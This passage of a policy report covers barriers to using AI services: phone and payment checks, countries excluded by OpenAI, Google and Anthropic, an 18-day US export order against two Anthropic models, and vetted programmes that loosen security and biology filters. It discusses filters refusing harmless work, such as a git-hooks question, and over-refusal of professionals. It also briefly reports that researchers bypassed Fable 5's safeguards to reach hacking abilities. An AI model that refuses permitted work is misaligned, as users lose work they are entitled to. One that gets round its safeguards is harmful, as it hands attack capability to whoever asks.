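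The payment rules are mostly commercial. Anthropic makes most API customers pay in advance, which protects any seller from unpaid bills, and preventing misuse doesn't explain why OpenAI sells API credits only in US dollars. Spending tiers, which let customers use more as they spend more, serve several purposes. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists protection against abuse, fair access and managing the load on its computers, and Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives a similar mix. OpenAI's block on payment methods from countries outside its list of supported countries, described in *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, is clearly a safeguard.

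### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | For the first API key and sometimes for Codex, its coding tool, but not generally for ChatGPT | For every new Claude account, from a supported location |
| How the code arrives | Text message, or WhatsApp in 12 countries | Text message |
| Paying for a subscription | Cards everywhere, local methods in some countries, or an app store | Cards, or an app store |
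| Paying for the API | Credits in US dollars | Prepaid credits, which expire after a year, or monthly invoices by arrangement |
| Spending tiers | Build, Launch and Grow, after $5, $100 and $500 in total purchases | Start, Build and Scale, which the company assigns automatically |

WhatsApp can replace a text message in 12 countries, none of them low-income: Egypt, India, Indonesia, Israel, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. This helps where text messages from abroad often go missing, but the customer still needs a mobile number.

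OpenAI prices ChatGPT subscriptions in 67 currencies, only four of them from Africa (Egypt, Nigeria, South Africa and Tanzania). Its local payment methods are UPI in India, Pix in Brazil, GoPay in Indonesia, GCash in the Philippines, MoMo in Vietnam, and Kakao Pay and Naver Pay in South Korea. Customers in Britain and the European Economic Area can also pay by bank debit. OpenAI lists no African mobile money service.

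Anthropic accepts only credit, debit and prepaid cards for its Team plan, not bank transfers, according to its *Team plan billing FAQs*. Its *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* says that API credits are non-refundable and expire after a year, so customers lose any they haven't used by then.

Spending tiers have become less of an obstacle. OpenAI's top tier used to require $1,000 in payments and at least 30 days since the first one, according to *How to move up in Usage Tiers*, a thread on its forum. The top tier now requires $500 and lists no waiting period. In October 2025, Anthropic still required cumulative purchases of $5 to $400, depending on the tier. It has since dropped this requirement, and customers using at least half of their current limits can request higher ones, according to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*

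Phone checks can also reject people who meet every condition. OpenAI warns that phone companies reissue old numbers, so a new owner may find that someone else has already used the number to open as many accounts as OpenAI allows. The new owner can then only contact support or wait. In *We couldn't verify your phone number*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user in California describes a week of failed attempts with an ordinary mobile number on three devices, and then with a spouse's number, which support didn't resolve.

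### Who has a card or a phone

The best figures on who could meet these requirements come from the Global Findex, a World Bank survey of about 145,000 adults in 141 economies in 2024. According to *The Little Data Book on Financial Inclusion* (World Bank, 2025), 78.7% of adults worldwide have a financial account, up from 50.6% in 2011. The share is 75% across low- and middle-income economies, according to the World Bank, and below 50% in low-income economies alone, according to the card network Visa.

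Even these accounts are often mobile money accounts, which people can use to pay electricity bills and shopkeepers but usually not an American software company. PaySpace Magazine's *Mobile Money Accounts Surpass Traditional Bank Use in Low Income Countries* reports that 32% of adults in low-income economies have mobile money and 26% have a bank account. Some have both, and fewer than 50% have any account, so at most 24% have mobile money alone.

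Card ownership is harder to establish. In the Findex survey, 54% of the people interviewed had a debit card, but the survey interviews a much larger share of the population in small countries than in large ones, and the World Bank warns against reading the raw counts as a share of the world's adults. In low-income economies, the share with a debit card is unlikely to be much above 26%, since an ordinary debit card draws on a bank account. A few mobile money companies issue virtual cards that work online.

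Phone checks exclude fewer people than payment checks. Worldwide, 85.7% of adults own a mobile phone, including 81.8% of women and 81.1% of adults in the poorest 40% of households. But Klapper, Singer and colleagues (2025) report in *The Global Findex Database 2025* that some owners, particularly in parts of sub-Saharan Africa, use a SIM card registered in someone else's name, and that women are often less likely than men to have one in their own. People without an ID also have trouble buying a SIM. Someone using a relative's SIM can receive a verification code but may lose the number later, and Anthropic doesn't let customers change the number on a Claude account.

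No study measures how many people payment and phone checks keep from using AI services, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the share of sign-ups or payments that fail. The nearest figure is in *The Global Findex Database 2025* (2025), a set of World Bank survey slides, which reports 530 million adults with a smartphone but no financial account, who could use a free chatbot but would have trouble paying for a better one.

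That figure doesn't measure how many people these rules exclude. It includes people who don't want a paid plan and people in China, which neither company serves, but leaves out everyone who has mobile money but no card. Many of the 530 million couldn't afford a subscription anyway, since lack of money is the main reason adults give for not having an account. The people most likely to want a paid AI model, such as programmers and graduates in cities, are also more likely than their neighbours to have a bank account, so the averages for low-income countries probably overstate the share of them these rules stop.

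### A programmer in Malawi

Suppose a freelance programmer in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, wants to build a customer-service tool on one of OpenAI's models. OpenAI serves Malawi, a low-income country, and opening an account takes only a few minutes, but getting the first API key requires a phone number. OpenAI doesn't send verification codes by WhatsApp in Malawi, so the code has to arrive by text message. The programmer can't get a key if the local network loses the message or if a previous owner of the number used up its allowed verifications.

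The next step is to buy $5 of credit. Malawians commonly use mobile money services such as Airtel Money and TNM Mpamba, and OpenAI accepts neither. A programmer who has only mobile money has to open a bank account and get a card that works on foreign websites, or find a virtual card.

The bank then has to approve a payment in dollars. Malawi has been short of foreign currency for years, and banks in countries with such shortages often restrict spending abroad. When Nigeria ran short of dollars in 2022, several of its banks cut foreign spending on naira cards to about $20 a month or stopped it. OpenAI cannot control these limits, and the customer may see only that the card was declined.

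If the bank approves the payment, OpenAI still has to accept the card. A card from Malawi meets the country rule, and so does one borrowed from a cousin in South Africa, but payment systems often treat a card from outside the user's country as a sign of fraud. Some advanced models also require an identity check. Minor obstacles add up. If, hypothetically, the programmer had a 90% chance of passing each of the five stages (the text message, the card, the bank's approval, OpenAI's acceptance and the identity check), the chance of passing all of them would be about 59%.

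With Claude, the phone check comes earlier, because even a free account requires it. A subscription wouldn't solve the programmer's problem either, since the Anthropic Pro plan doesn't include API use.

Misuse prevention explains only part of this exclusion. The phone check and the rule on supported countries are safeguards, but someone with only mobile money can't pay because OpenAI hasn't connected its checkout to the local payment system, and the bank's dollar limit has nothing to do with AI. Accepting Airtel Money would therefore help this programmer more than relaxing the safeguards.

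### Cards from sanctioned countries

Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Cards from Russian banks stopped working abroad and on foreign websites, although they still work inside Russia over a domestic network. Sanctions have blocked ordinary Visa and Mastercard payments in Iran for much longer. Anyone who relied on these cards lost the usual way to pay for AI services, although the card networks weren't trying to prevent AI misuse.

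The loss makes little difference to official access inside these countries, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve them anyway. It matters more to people who have left. A Russian who has just moved to Armenia lives in a supported region, but a Russian bank card won't work there, and OpenAI's rules would bar it anyway because it comes from an unsupported country. A local bank account solves the problem, though a new arrival may need a residence permit or proof of income to open one. Nobody has counted how many emigrants this affects, and it probably delays most of them by weeks or months.

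### What has made access easier

Free versions have helped the most people. ChatGPT's free version requires no card and generally no phone number, so the obstacles above mainly affect people who want stronger models, higher limits or the API.

India shows how much a company can change its pricing and payment methods when it wants a market. Before OpenAI introduced rupee prices, Indian subscribers paid in dollars and often bore conversion charges. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Rolls Out India Pricing; UPI Payments Now Accepted* gives the new monthly prices as 399 rupees for the Go plan and 1,999 for Plus. When rupee pricing launched, OpenAI accepted UPI, India's most widely used digital payment system, for every plan, but it now does so only for Go and Plus.

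Anthropic has moved more slowly in India, its second-largest market. Outlook Business reports that subscribers faced conversion costs, an 18% tax on foreign transactions and bank fees until the company introduced rupee prices. According to Deccan Chronicle, Claude Pro costs 2,399 rupees a month, or 2,000 with annual billing, but Anthropic did not accept UPI when it launched these prices. Customers had to pay by card or through Apple's or Google's app store.

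People elsewhere can also get around the card requirement through app stores, which charge in local currency. Google's store accepts mobile money in some African countries, including Kenya. App stores work for subscriptions but not for API credits, so they help someone who wants a better chatbot more than someone who wants to build a product.

Price would still exclude many people even if every payment method worked. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, about 2% of average income per person worldwide and more than a third in Malawi. Cheaper regional plans such as Go reduce that burden, and local wallets remove the need for a card. OpenAI accepts GCash, GoPay and MoMo, which suggests that it doesn't consider bank cards essential for preventing abuse, so the absence of African mobile money looks like a commercial choice. Tanzania is the clearest case, because OpenAI lists prices in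 Tanzanian shillings and mobile money is widespread there, but customers still have to pay by card on its website.

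## Which countries are shut out, and who decides?

The programmer in Malawi at least lives in a country that OpenAI serves. People in China, Russia and Iran can't solve the problem by finding a better payment card, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all leave those countries off their lists of supported regions. The companies draw up these lists themselves. They exclude some countries because American law leaves them little choice, and others for reasons they don't publish. In June 2026 the US government made the choice for one of the companies, with an order against foreigners that also cut off Americans for 18 days.

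### Who is missing

All three companies list the places they serve but not the places they exclude. OpenAI states that it does not publish a separate list of unsupported countries. The table compares the lists for the most populous countries missing from them. The OpenAI column uses OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?* and the Google column uses Google's page for developers, both as they stood in June 2026. The Anthropic column uses *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), a Chinese-language article by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, which names 11 missing countries, though there may be others. The populations are rounded United Nations estimates for 2024.

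| Country | People (millions) | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,420 | No | No | No |
| Russia | 145 | No | No | No |
| Iran | 92 | No | No | No |
| Myanmar | 55 | Yes | No | No |
| Afghanistan | 43 | Yes | No | No |
| Yemen | 41 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Venezuela | 28 | No | Yes | No |
| North Korea | 26 | No | No | No |
| Syria | 25 | No | No | No |
| Cuba | 11 | No | No | No |
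| Belarus | 9 | No | No | No |

Seven countries are missing from all three lists. About 1.73 billion people live in them, roughly a fifth of the world's population, and more than four-fifths of those people are in China. Adding the other countries missing from each company's list brings the total to about 1.76 billion people for OpenAI, 1.83 billion for Google and 1.9 billion for Anthropic. Far fewer would sign up if they could, since these totals include children and people with no internet connection.

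The lists also have some oddities. OpenAI and Google both leave out Hong Kong and Macau but serve Taiwan. Google serves Kosovo, but OpenAI doesn't. Google's list also includes Heard Island, which is uninhabited. Google's list applies to the Gemini API and to AI Studio, a tool for developers. Google suggests that people elsewhere try the same models through Vertex AI, its cloud service, so a country's absence from the list doesn't always mean that Google offers nothing there.

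All three lists include Ukraine, but not always all of it. OpenAI adds "with certain exceptions" and doesn't name them. According to Life.ru's *Anthropic исключила Крым и новые регионы РФ из зоны доступа* (2026), Anthropic excludes Crimea and the regions of Donetsk, Kherson, Luhansk and Zaporizhzhia. Meduza found no difference between Anthropic's lists from May and November, although Life.ru, a Russian outlet with state funding, presented the exclusion as new. If Anthropic applies the wording literally, people in cities such as Zaporizhzhia, which Ukraine held through the first years of the full-scale war, would lose access because of an occupation they had escaped.

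### Why a country is missing

Anthropic cites legal, regulatory and security risks in general but gives no reasons for individual countries, and OpenAI and Google publish their lists without explanation. All three are American companies under the same American laws, so if one of them serves a country, the law probably doesn't forbid the others to do so.

Sanctions law explains the clearest exclusions. The United States prohibits nearly all business with Cuba, Iran and North Korea, and with Crimea and the Russian-held parts of Donetsk and Luhansk. But in 2022 it loosened its Iran rules so that American companies could offer Iranians online services such as video calls, web maps and automated translation. A company could argue that a chatbot is a similar service, but it would risk heavy penalties for very little revenue. Some countries remain excluded even after sanctions are lifted. The United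 States ended most of its sanctions on Syria in 2025, and a year later the country was still missing from OpenAI's and Google's lists of supported countries.

Sanctions on Russia and Belarus are extensive, but they mostly target particular banks, companies, officials and industries, and don't clearly forbid selling a chatbot subscription to a teacher in Minsk. American law also lets companies sell to ordinary Chinese consumers, as Apple does. Companies' own security policies are probably a bigger reason these countries are shut out. Anthropic is the most explicit about its policy. It calls China an adversarial nation and wants to keep its models away from firms that the Chinese state can control.

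Some of the countries that AI companies exclude also block the services themselves. China requires companies to register public chatbots with its regulators, and its internet filters block ChatGPT and most Google services. If OpenAI added China to its list of supported countries, most people there would still need a VPN to reach ChatGPT. North Korea lets almost nobody onto the global internet. Supporting these countries would therefore help fewer people than their populations suggest, though it would help VPN users and companies with foreign offices.

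Regulatory caution used to exclude many more people in rich countries. VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries* reports that in 2023 Anthropic opened Claude to 95 countries but not Canada. Google's chatbot, then called Bard, was also unavailable there, although ChatGPT was available. Claude reached Canada and the European Union in 2024. That year Google wrote that it would expand Gemini gradually, in line with local regulations and its own AI principles. No populous country now seems to be excluded mainly because of regulatory caution.

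That leaves four countries. OpenAI serves Myanmar, Afghanistan and Yemen, and Google serves Yemen and Venezuela, so American law alone can't explain why Anthropic serves none of the four. Low expected revenue, the cost of screening customers against sanctions lists and a stricter view of the risks could each play a part. Anthropic hasn't published its reasoning, so a student in Yangon can't contest the specific reasons for being excluded.

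Location rules can also block people who live in supported countries. OpenAI warns that travellers may have trouble logging in from an unsupported country, and that the error can persist after they return home. It advises clearing the browser's cache and cookies. Subscribers who lose access altogether have to ask support to cancel. Anthropic's phone check can block people who have moved to a supported country. Under the rule in Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*, as it stood in late 2025, a Venezuelan who had moved to Spain and kept their old number couldn't log in.

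### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic's terms already prohibited use in unsupported regions, but companies from those regions kept access through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to organisations that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever they operate. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected. An observer quoted in Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) called it the first formal, public ban of this kind by a major US AI company.

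"Directly or indirectly" matters because owners can hold a company through others. Suppose a Beijing group owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a Berlin software firm. Multiplying the stakes gives the group 36% of the firm, which is under the limit. But the group still controls the firm, because it can outvote the holding company's other owners, and the holding company can outvote the firm's other owners.

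The policy in force since 12 November 2026 would cover this arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) describes a ban on organisations that are incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, and on those controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) adds that the ban covers Claude's website, coding tool and API, as well as Claude models accessed through cloud platforms and resellers. It applies to these organisations regardless of their employees' citizenship or where those employees work.

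Russian media reported the November policy as a new ban. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, presents most of its changes as clarifications of existing rules. Kommersant reports that, before going public, Anthropic wanted to stop taking revenue from customers who break its regional rules. Kommersant's account and Anthropic's can both be true, since a company can enforce an old rule more strictly without changing it.

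The practical effect is easiest to see in individual cases. The examples in the table are invented, and the results follow the written rules.

| Case | Access to Claude | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian citizen who lives in Canada and works for a Canadian firm | Allowed | Residence and employer |
| A French engineer on a six-month posting to Shanghai | Barred during the posting | Physical location |
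| An Indian programmer in Singapore who works for a Beijing company | Barred, at least for work | Employer's headquarters |
| A London design studio that a Chinese company owns by 60% | Barred | Majority ownership |
| A London design studio in which a Chinese company holds 30% and has no control | Allowed | Neither majority nor control |

Under Anthropic's written rules, none of these cases depends on nationality, but complaints about accounts being closed after passport checks raise the question of whether Anthropic always follows those rules.

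It is unclear whether the ownership test would bar a German start-up wholly owned by a Russian entrepreneur who has settled in Berlin. If the test covers people *in* an unsupported region, as EconoTimes words it, the start-up is eligible because its owner lives in Germany. If it covers people *from* such a region, as Meduza and Kommersant put it, the start-up may be barred. The restriction would then also apply to emigrants who left because of their government. Anthropic could remove the doubt with a sentence defining whose ownership counts.

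The written rules also don't settle whether an employee of a barred company may keep a private account for use at home. The ban on employees is meant to stop a company from getting around the rules by having its staff use personal accounts for work. It makes less sense for someone who uses Claude to plan meals. An AI provider can't easily tell the two uses apart without reading the conversations, so a blanket ban is simpler, though harder on honest employees.

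The ownership rule could also reduce Anthropic's revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", an executive told the Financial Times, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. Enforcing all the company's terms affects much more revenue. TMTPost reports, from Anthropic's share-sale prospectus, that 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers whom the company later found in breach of its policies or commercial terms. That is between $1.65 billion and $2.3 billion of about $33 billion. TMTPost assumes that Chinese users supplied a large part of it, but the figure covers every kind of breach, so it can't show how many people used Claude from unsupported regions.

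Since 20 November, OpenAI has also reviewed third-party platforms that connect users directly to its models, and these platforms must meet its safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations, EconoTimes reports. Customers in unsupported countries who relied on such a platform may lose access. Customers in supported countries may also lose access if their platform fails the review.

### Firms, governments and the people who live under them

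Anthropic says it adopted the ownership rule because states can pressure firms and because its models could be copied. It argues that a subsidiary's location and its employees' views offer little protection, because the state can pressure the company wherever it operates.

This is a strong argument against serving large technology companies. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and a big company can easily collect the many questions and answers needed to copy a model. Anthropic also raises the commercial concern that such firms could use its models to compete with American and allied companies. A rule that protects national security and also handicaps rivals deserves more scrutiny than one that only costs its author money. Still, Anthropic expected to lose sales that competitors could win, which suggests that commercial advantage was not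 its main motive.

The argument is weaker for individuals. A nurse in Minsk or a student in Havana has no say in what the state does, and a chat about homework contains nothing an intelligence service would want. Shutting such people out punishes them for the actions of a government they may oppose. It also leaves them with the chatbots that government approves, which in China avoid politically sensitive subjects. Dissidents and independent journalists may have the most to gain from a foreign service.

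Defenders of the location rules can argue that companies can't tell students from people working for the state. A laboratory that wants to copy a model can spread its questions over thousands of personal accounts, and an official can sign up as a private citizen. This argument has some force for China, where several companies have the skill and motive to copy a frontier model, but much less for Yemen or Cuba. Low usage limits would also make bulk copying harder while still giving students access, though resellers who pool accounts would make the limits less effective.

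The size of the loss also varies. People in China have capable home-grown models, so they lose less from an American company's refusal to serve them than one would expect from the population figures. Someone in Afghanistan with a weak connection and an old laptop has fewer substitutes, even though open-weight models are free to download.

China's intelligence law applies to citizens as well as organisations, so a Chinese engineer at a Canadian company could in principle come under the same pressure, perhaps through relatives at home. If compulsion by a government were the only test, a consistent rule would therefore have to consider citizenship. Anthropic's published policy doesn't, but the US Commerce Department did, and not only for Chinese citizens.

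### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, 12 June 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the letter barred the company from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Legally, Anthropic needed a licence for each such release. The company couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

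Fable 5 is built on Mythos and has safeguards that keep ordinary users from accessing Mythos's hacking abilities. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass those safeguards. The method might have let someone find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

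Anthropic replied that the bypass worked in only one specific case. It also believed that the same method would draw similar abilities out of models that faced no such order, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It argued that applying this standard across the industry would practically stop new releases. The company did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but wanted that power to come from a statute, with a fair and transparent process.

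Some observers doubted that the bypass was the real reason. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms allowing any lawful military use. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, couldn't tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and called it "cartoonish" either way. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic for giving the government its justification by advertising how dangerous its models were. The bypass and the earlier dispute may both have played a part, since a real weakness in the safeguards could have given officials who already disliked Anthropic a reason to act.

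On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent another. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic announced that the government had approved the model for a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not help the far larger number of people who had used Fable 5.

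The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, after tests of a new safeguard, and Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. The table shows who lost what.

| Group | What they lost on 12 June | When they could get it back |
|---|---|---|
| US citizens who used Fable 5 | Access, although the order didn't apply to them | 1 July |
| Fable 5 users in other supported countries | Access | 1 July |
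| US infrastructure operators on the trusted list | Mythos 5 | From 26 June |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Both models | Mythos 5 from 26 June, Fable 5 after the withdrawal |

Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Most could switch to Opus 4.8, so the typical user probably spent a few weeks with a weaker assistant. Businesses that had built products on Fable 5 fared worse because they had to change models over a weekend. Network defenders lost a tool for finding flaws, while attackers kept whatever other models they were using. Anthropic, which had confidentially filed for a share sale earlier that month, had to explain to investors how a single letter could shut down its best products.

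Some losses are hard to measure. The order barred foreign researchers at Anthropic from using a system they may have helped to build. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, predicted that it would push many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home. No figures are available to test that prediction, and an order that lasted 18 days may have had little effect on a decision as large as leaving the country.

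### Was the order lawful?

The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly, for instance to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The letters normally name a customer or a type of buyer, but this one covered every foreigner, and roughly 96% of the world's people live outside the United States.

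According to Mayer Brown, the letter rested on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, let the department require a licence when an item might reach a military-intelligence service in a country of concern, such as China or Russia.

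Mayer Brown's lawyers saw problems with both legal grounds for the ban. They knew of no earlier case of the department treating an AI model itself as controlled technology. A 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered model weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of a model. Legally, "technology" means information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify one. The military-intelligence provision applies to particular countries, so it is a strange basis for a ban that also covered Canadians.

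The most far-reaching question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Someone who types a question into Claude receives an answer but not the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote access to software on a company's servers is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over such access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

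The government's case has some merit. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. A ban limited to China and Russia would also have been easy to evade, since an intelligence officer can use a VPN and a Canadian account. The lawyers also suggest that the order can be read more narrowly, as an attempt to control what these particular models could do for an attacker rather than a claim of authority over AI models in general.

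But the evasion argument also works against a ban on foreigners, because an officer who can borrow a Canadian account can borrow an American one. The bypass was a weakness in the safeguards that an American criminal could have used as easily as a foreign spy. Fixing the safeguard would stop both, and the order ended only after tests of a new safeguard.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. No court seems to have ruled on the question before the withdrawal. The department therefore never had to defend its view that remote access is an export, and it could use the same reasoning again. Stanciuc described the order as a reversal of American policy. In May 2025 the department had announced that it would rescind the earlier rule on AI exports, saying the rule would have burdened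 companies and stifled innovation.

Mayer Brown expected that the department could later replace one-off letters with a published control based on a model's technical abilities, so that companies would know in advance which models need a licence. The government has used requests as well as orders. On the day of the second letter, another developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, identifies the developer as OpenAI and calls the overall result a licensing system in practice.

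### What a rule by nationality requires

Anthropic could have obeyed a rule about countries within hours because it already had one. But the internet connections, phone numbers and bank cards that help enforce that rule don't show nationality. A Brazilian postgraduate in Boston, for example, may have an American phone number, bank card and internet connection.

A company that receives an order like the one in June has two safe options. It can cut off everyone, as Anthropic did, or it can collect proof of nationality from everyone, including citizens the order doesn't cover. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for users' nationality. For a multinational employer, this would mean checking its own employees' proof of nationality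 before giving them a software tool.

Guessing users' nationality is not a realistic alternative. If a company inferred it from language, phone records and payment details, and guessed right for 99% of 100 million American users, it would still cut off a million citizens. Letting a foreigner through by mistake could also breach export law, under which wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. Facing that penalty, a company would err towards excluding too many people.

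Proof of citizenship is hard to collect, since only about half of Americans have a valid passport and an ordinary driving licence isn't enough. US export rules don't normally count permanent residents or people granted asylum as "foreign persons", though news reports in June described a ban on all non-citizens. If the usual definition applied, a company would have had to check immigration status as well, and would have been wrong to refuse a green-card holder for having a foreign passport.

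Anthropic started asking some users for identity documents in April, two months before the order, so the order can't have been the original reason. But the order gave every AI company a new reason to keep such records, because a company that already knows its users' nationalities can obey the next order without switching off its service for everyone. Most customers would then be better off, but foreign users would lose access just as quickly, and with less public protest because Americans would not notice.

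The exemption of 26 June points to a different approach. The government approved organisations and let them extend access to their foreign employees, so an Indian engineer at an approved power company could use Mythos 5. This spares companies from sorting millions of individuals by nationality. But it only helps people whose employers are large or important enough for Washington to vet, which leaves out, for example, a freelance programmer in Nairobi.

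## Who is blocked by filters on security and biology questions, and who is let through?

Under its June exemption, the US government approved organisations, which could then give their staff access. OpenAI and Anthropic run similar arrangements all year, but mainly sort people by the work they do. Their filters block certain questions about hacking and biology by default, and people whose jobs involve such questions can apply to have the filters loosened.

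### Why ordinary work sets off a filter

Neither a question nor the model's answer reliably shows why the person is asking. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weak points, need the same attack code as criminals. Similarly, Anthropic points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

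Anthropic blocks some uses for everyone, including extortion and mass destruction of data. By default, it also blocks what it calls "high risk dual use", such as writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), but it lets approved defenders through. Nobody needs approval to review code, fix known flaws or sort security alerts.

The filters also block harmless work. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code in April 2026 to find interesting patterns in the new settings for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Claude Code returned an error message about "violative cyber content". Anthropic warns approved users that permitted work may still be blocked, and OpenAI tells its own approved users that some safeguards can still apply.

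### What the published error rates leave out

Anthropic has reported very low error rates for some of its filters. In early 2025 it found that a filter for weapons-related questions raised the share of refused requests in real use by 0.38 percentage points. A year later it reported a refusal rate of about 0.05% for a newer version. These are averages over all users, most of whom never ask about pathogens. If one request in a thousand came from a professional biologist, a filter could block half of those requests and still have a refusal rate of 0.05%.

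Fable 5's filter at first blocked nearly all biology questions. After an 85% cut in blocks in August 2026, a doctor who used to trigger the filter 20 times a month might trigger it three times. A virologist would probably notice much less difference, because Anthropic still restricts that work.

Anthropic defends the broad filter by saying that the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months. Biologists would have gained little from that delay, since they would have had only the older models either way. But this defence justifies keeping qualified researchers out only while Anthropic was refining the filter, not indefinitely.

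In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, but it doesn't estimate how many are affected.

### What the programmes ask for

The table sets out the main vetted-access programmes as the companies described them in late 2026.

| Programme | Who can apply | Main proof |
|---|---|---|
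| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Identity or business check, description of the work, secure logins |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations that do authorised attack testing | Certificates, accreditation or past work, plus background checks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems such as power grids | Proof of that authorisation and a review involving the US government |
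| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | For individuals, a paid plan, a hardware security key and an identity check |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Business and enterprise organisations | Separate approval with stronger verification |
| OpenAI, biology access to its general models | Organisations | Proof of affiliation, a suitable research purpose, controls on staff |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement, and labs at US universities | Organisation check and research plans |

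Anthropic also has a Life Sciences Verification Program, which loosens the biology filters on its Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. In early September the program was open by invitation only, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Google has also restricted some specialist tools. In April 2025 it offered Sec-Gemini, an experimental security model, free for research to organisations and professionals it selected.

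Approval for security work covers only security, so a microbiologist who also does penetration testing could join Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and still be subject to the biology filter.

### Independent researchers and small firms

The common complaint that vetted access gives large firms tools that small firms and independent researchers can't get is only partly true of Anthropic's security programme. Individuals can apply for Defense Access, which covers the same models that large companies use, including Mythos 5.2. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, compared with about seven business days earlier in the autumn. Individuals can't get Red Team Access, so a freelance researcher may analyse malware and confirm that a flaw is real but can't have the filters loosened for building attack tools.

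The Red Team rules make some allowance for small testing firms. A firm can be considered if it has one proof in its own name, such as a recent public credit for discovering a software flaw. Otherwise it must be at least a year old, publish information about its services, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. A one-person firm without such a proof therefore fails, however good the tester is. The certificates are also expensive. The course and exam for OSCP, one of those Anthropic names, cost roughly $1,700, more than two years of average income in Malawi.

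AppSec Santa (2026), a security site, reports that Claude blocked its writer in the morning and that the writer was approved by the afternoon. The writer suspects that early approvals went mainly to people with published work tied to an organisation, but this is one person's impression of the programme's first weeks, before Anthropic introduced the tiers.

The complaint fits OpenAI better. Individuals can get only Daybreak Blue, which loosens the filters on models such as GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra. Loosened filters on Astra and access to the specialised security models require Daybreak Red, which companies can apply for but individuals can't. An independent researcher, or a company with only Blue, therefore has to choose between an older model with fewer refusals and the newest one with the standard filters. OpenAI says it is working on loosening Astra's filters for Blue users.

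Individuals also have little recourse if OpenAI turns them down. In *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher at a large company says Anthropic approved them at once. When they applied to OpenAI for help with personal research, the document check succeeded, but OpenAI replied that it couldn't verify their identity or that the account was ineligible, and support said it could do nothing. In August, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals. It now lets people try again if the verification page offers the option, but still tells applicants that support staff can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it.

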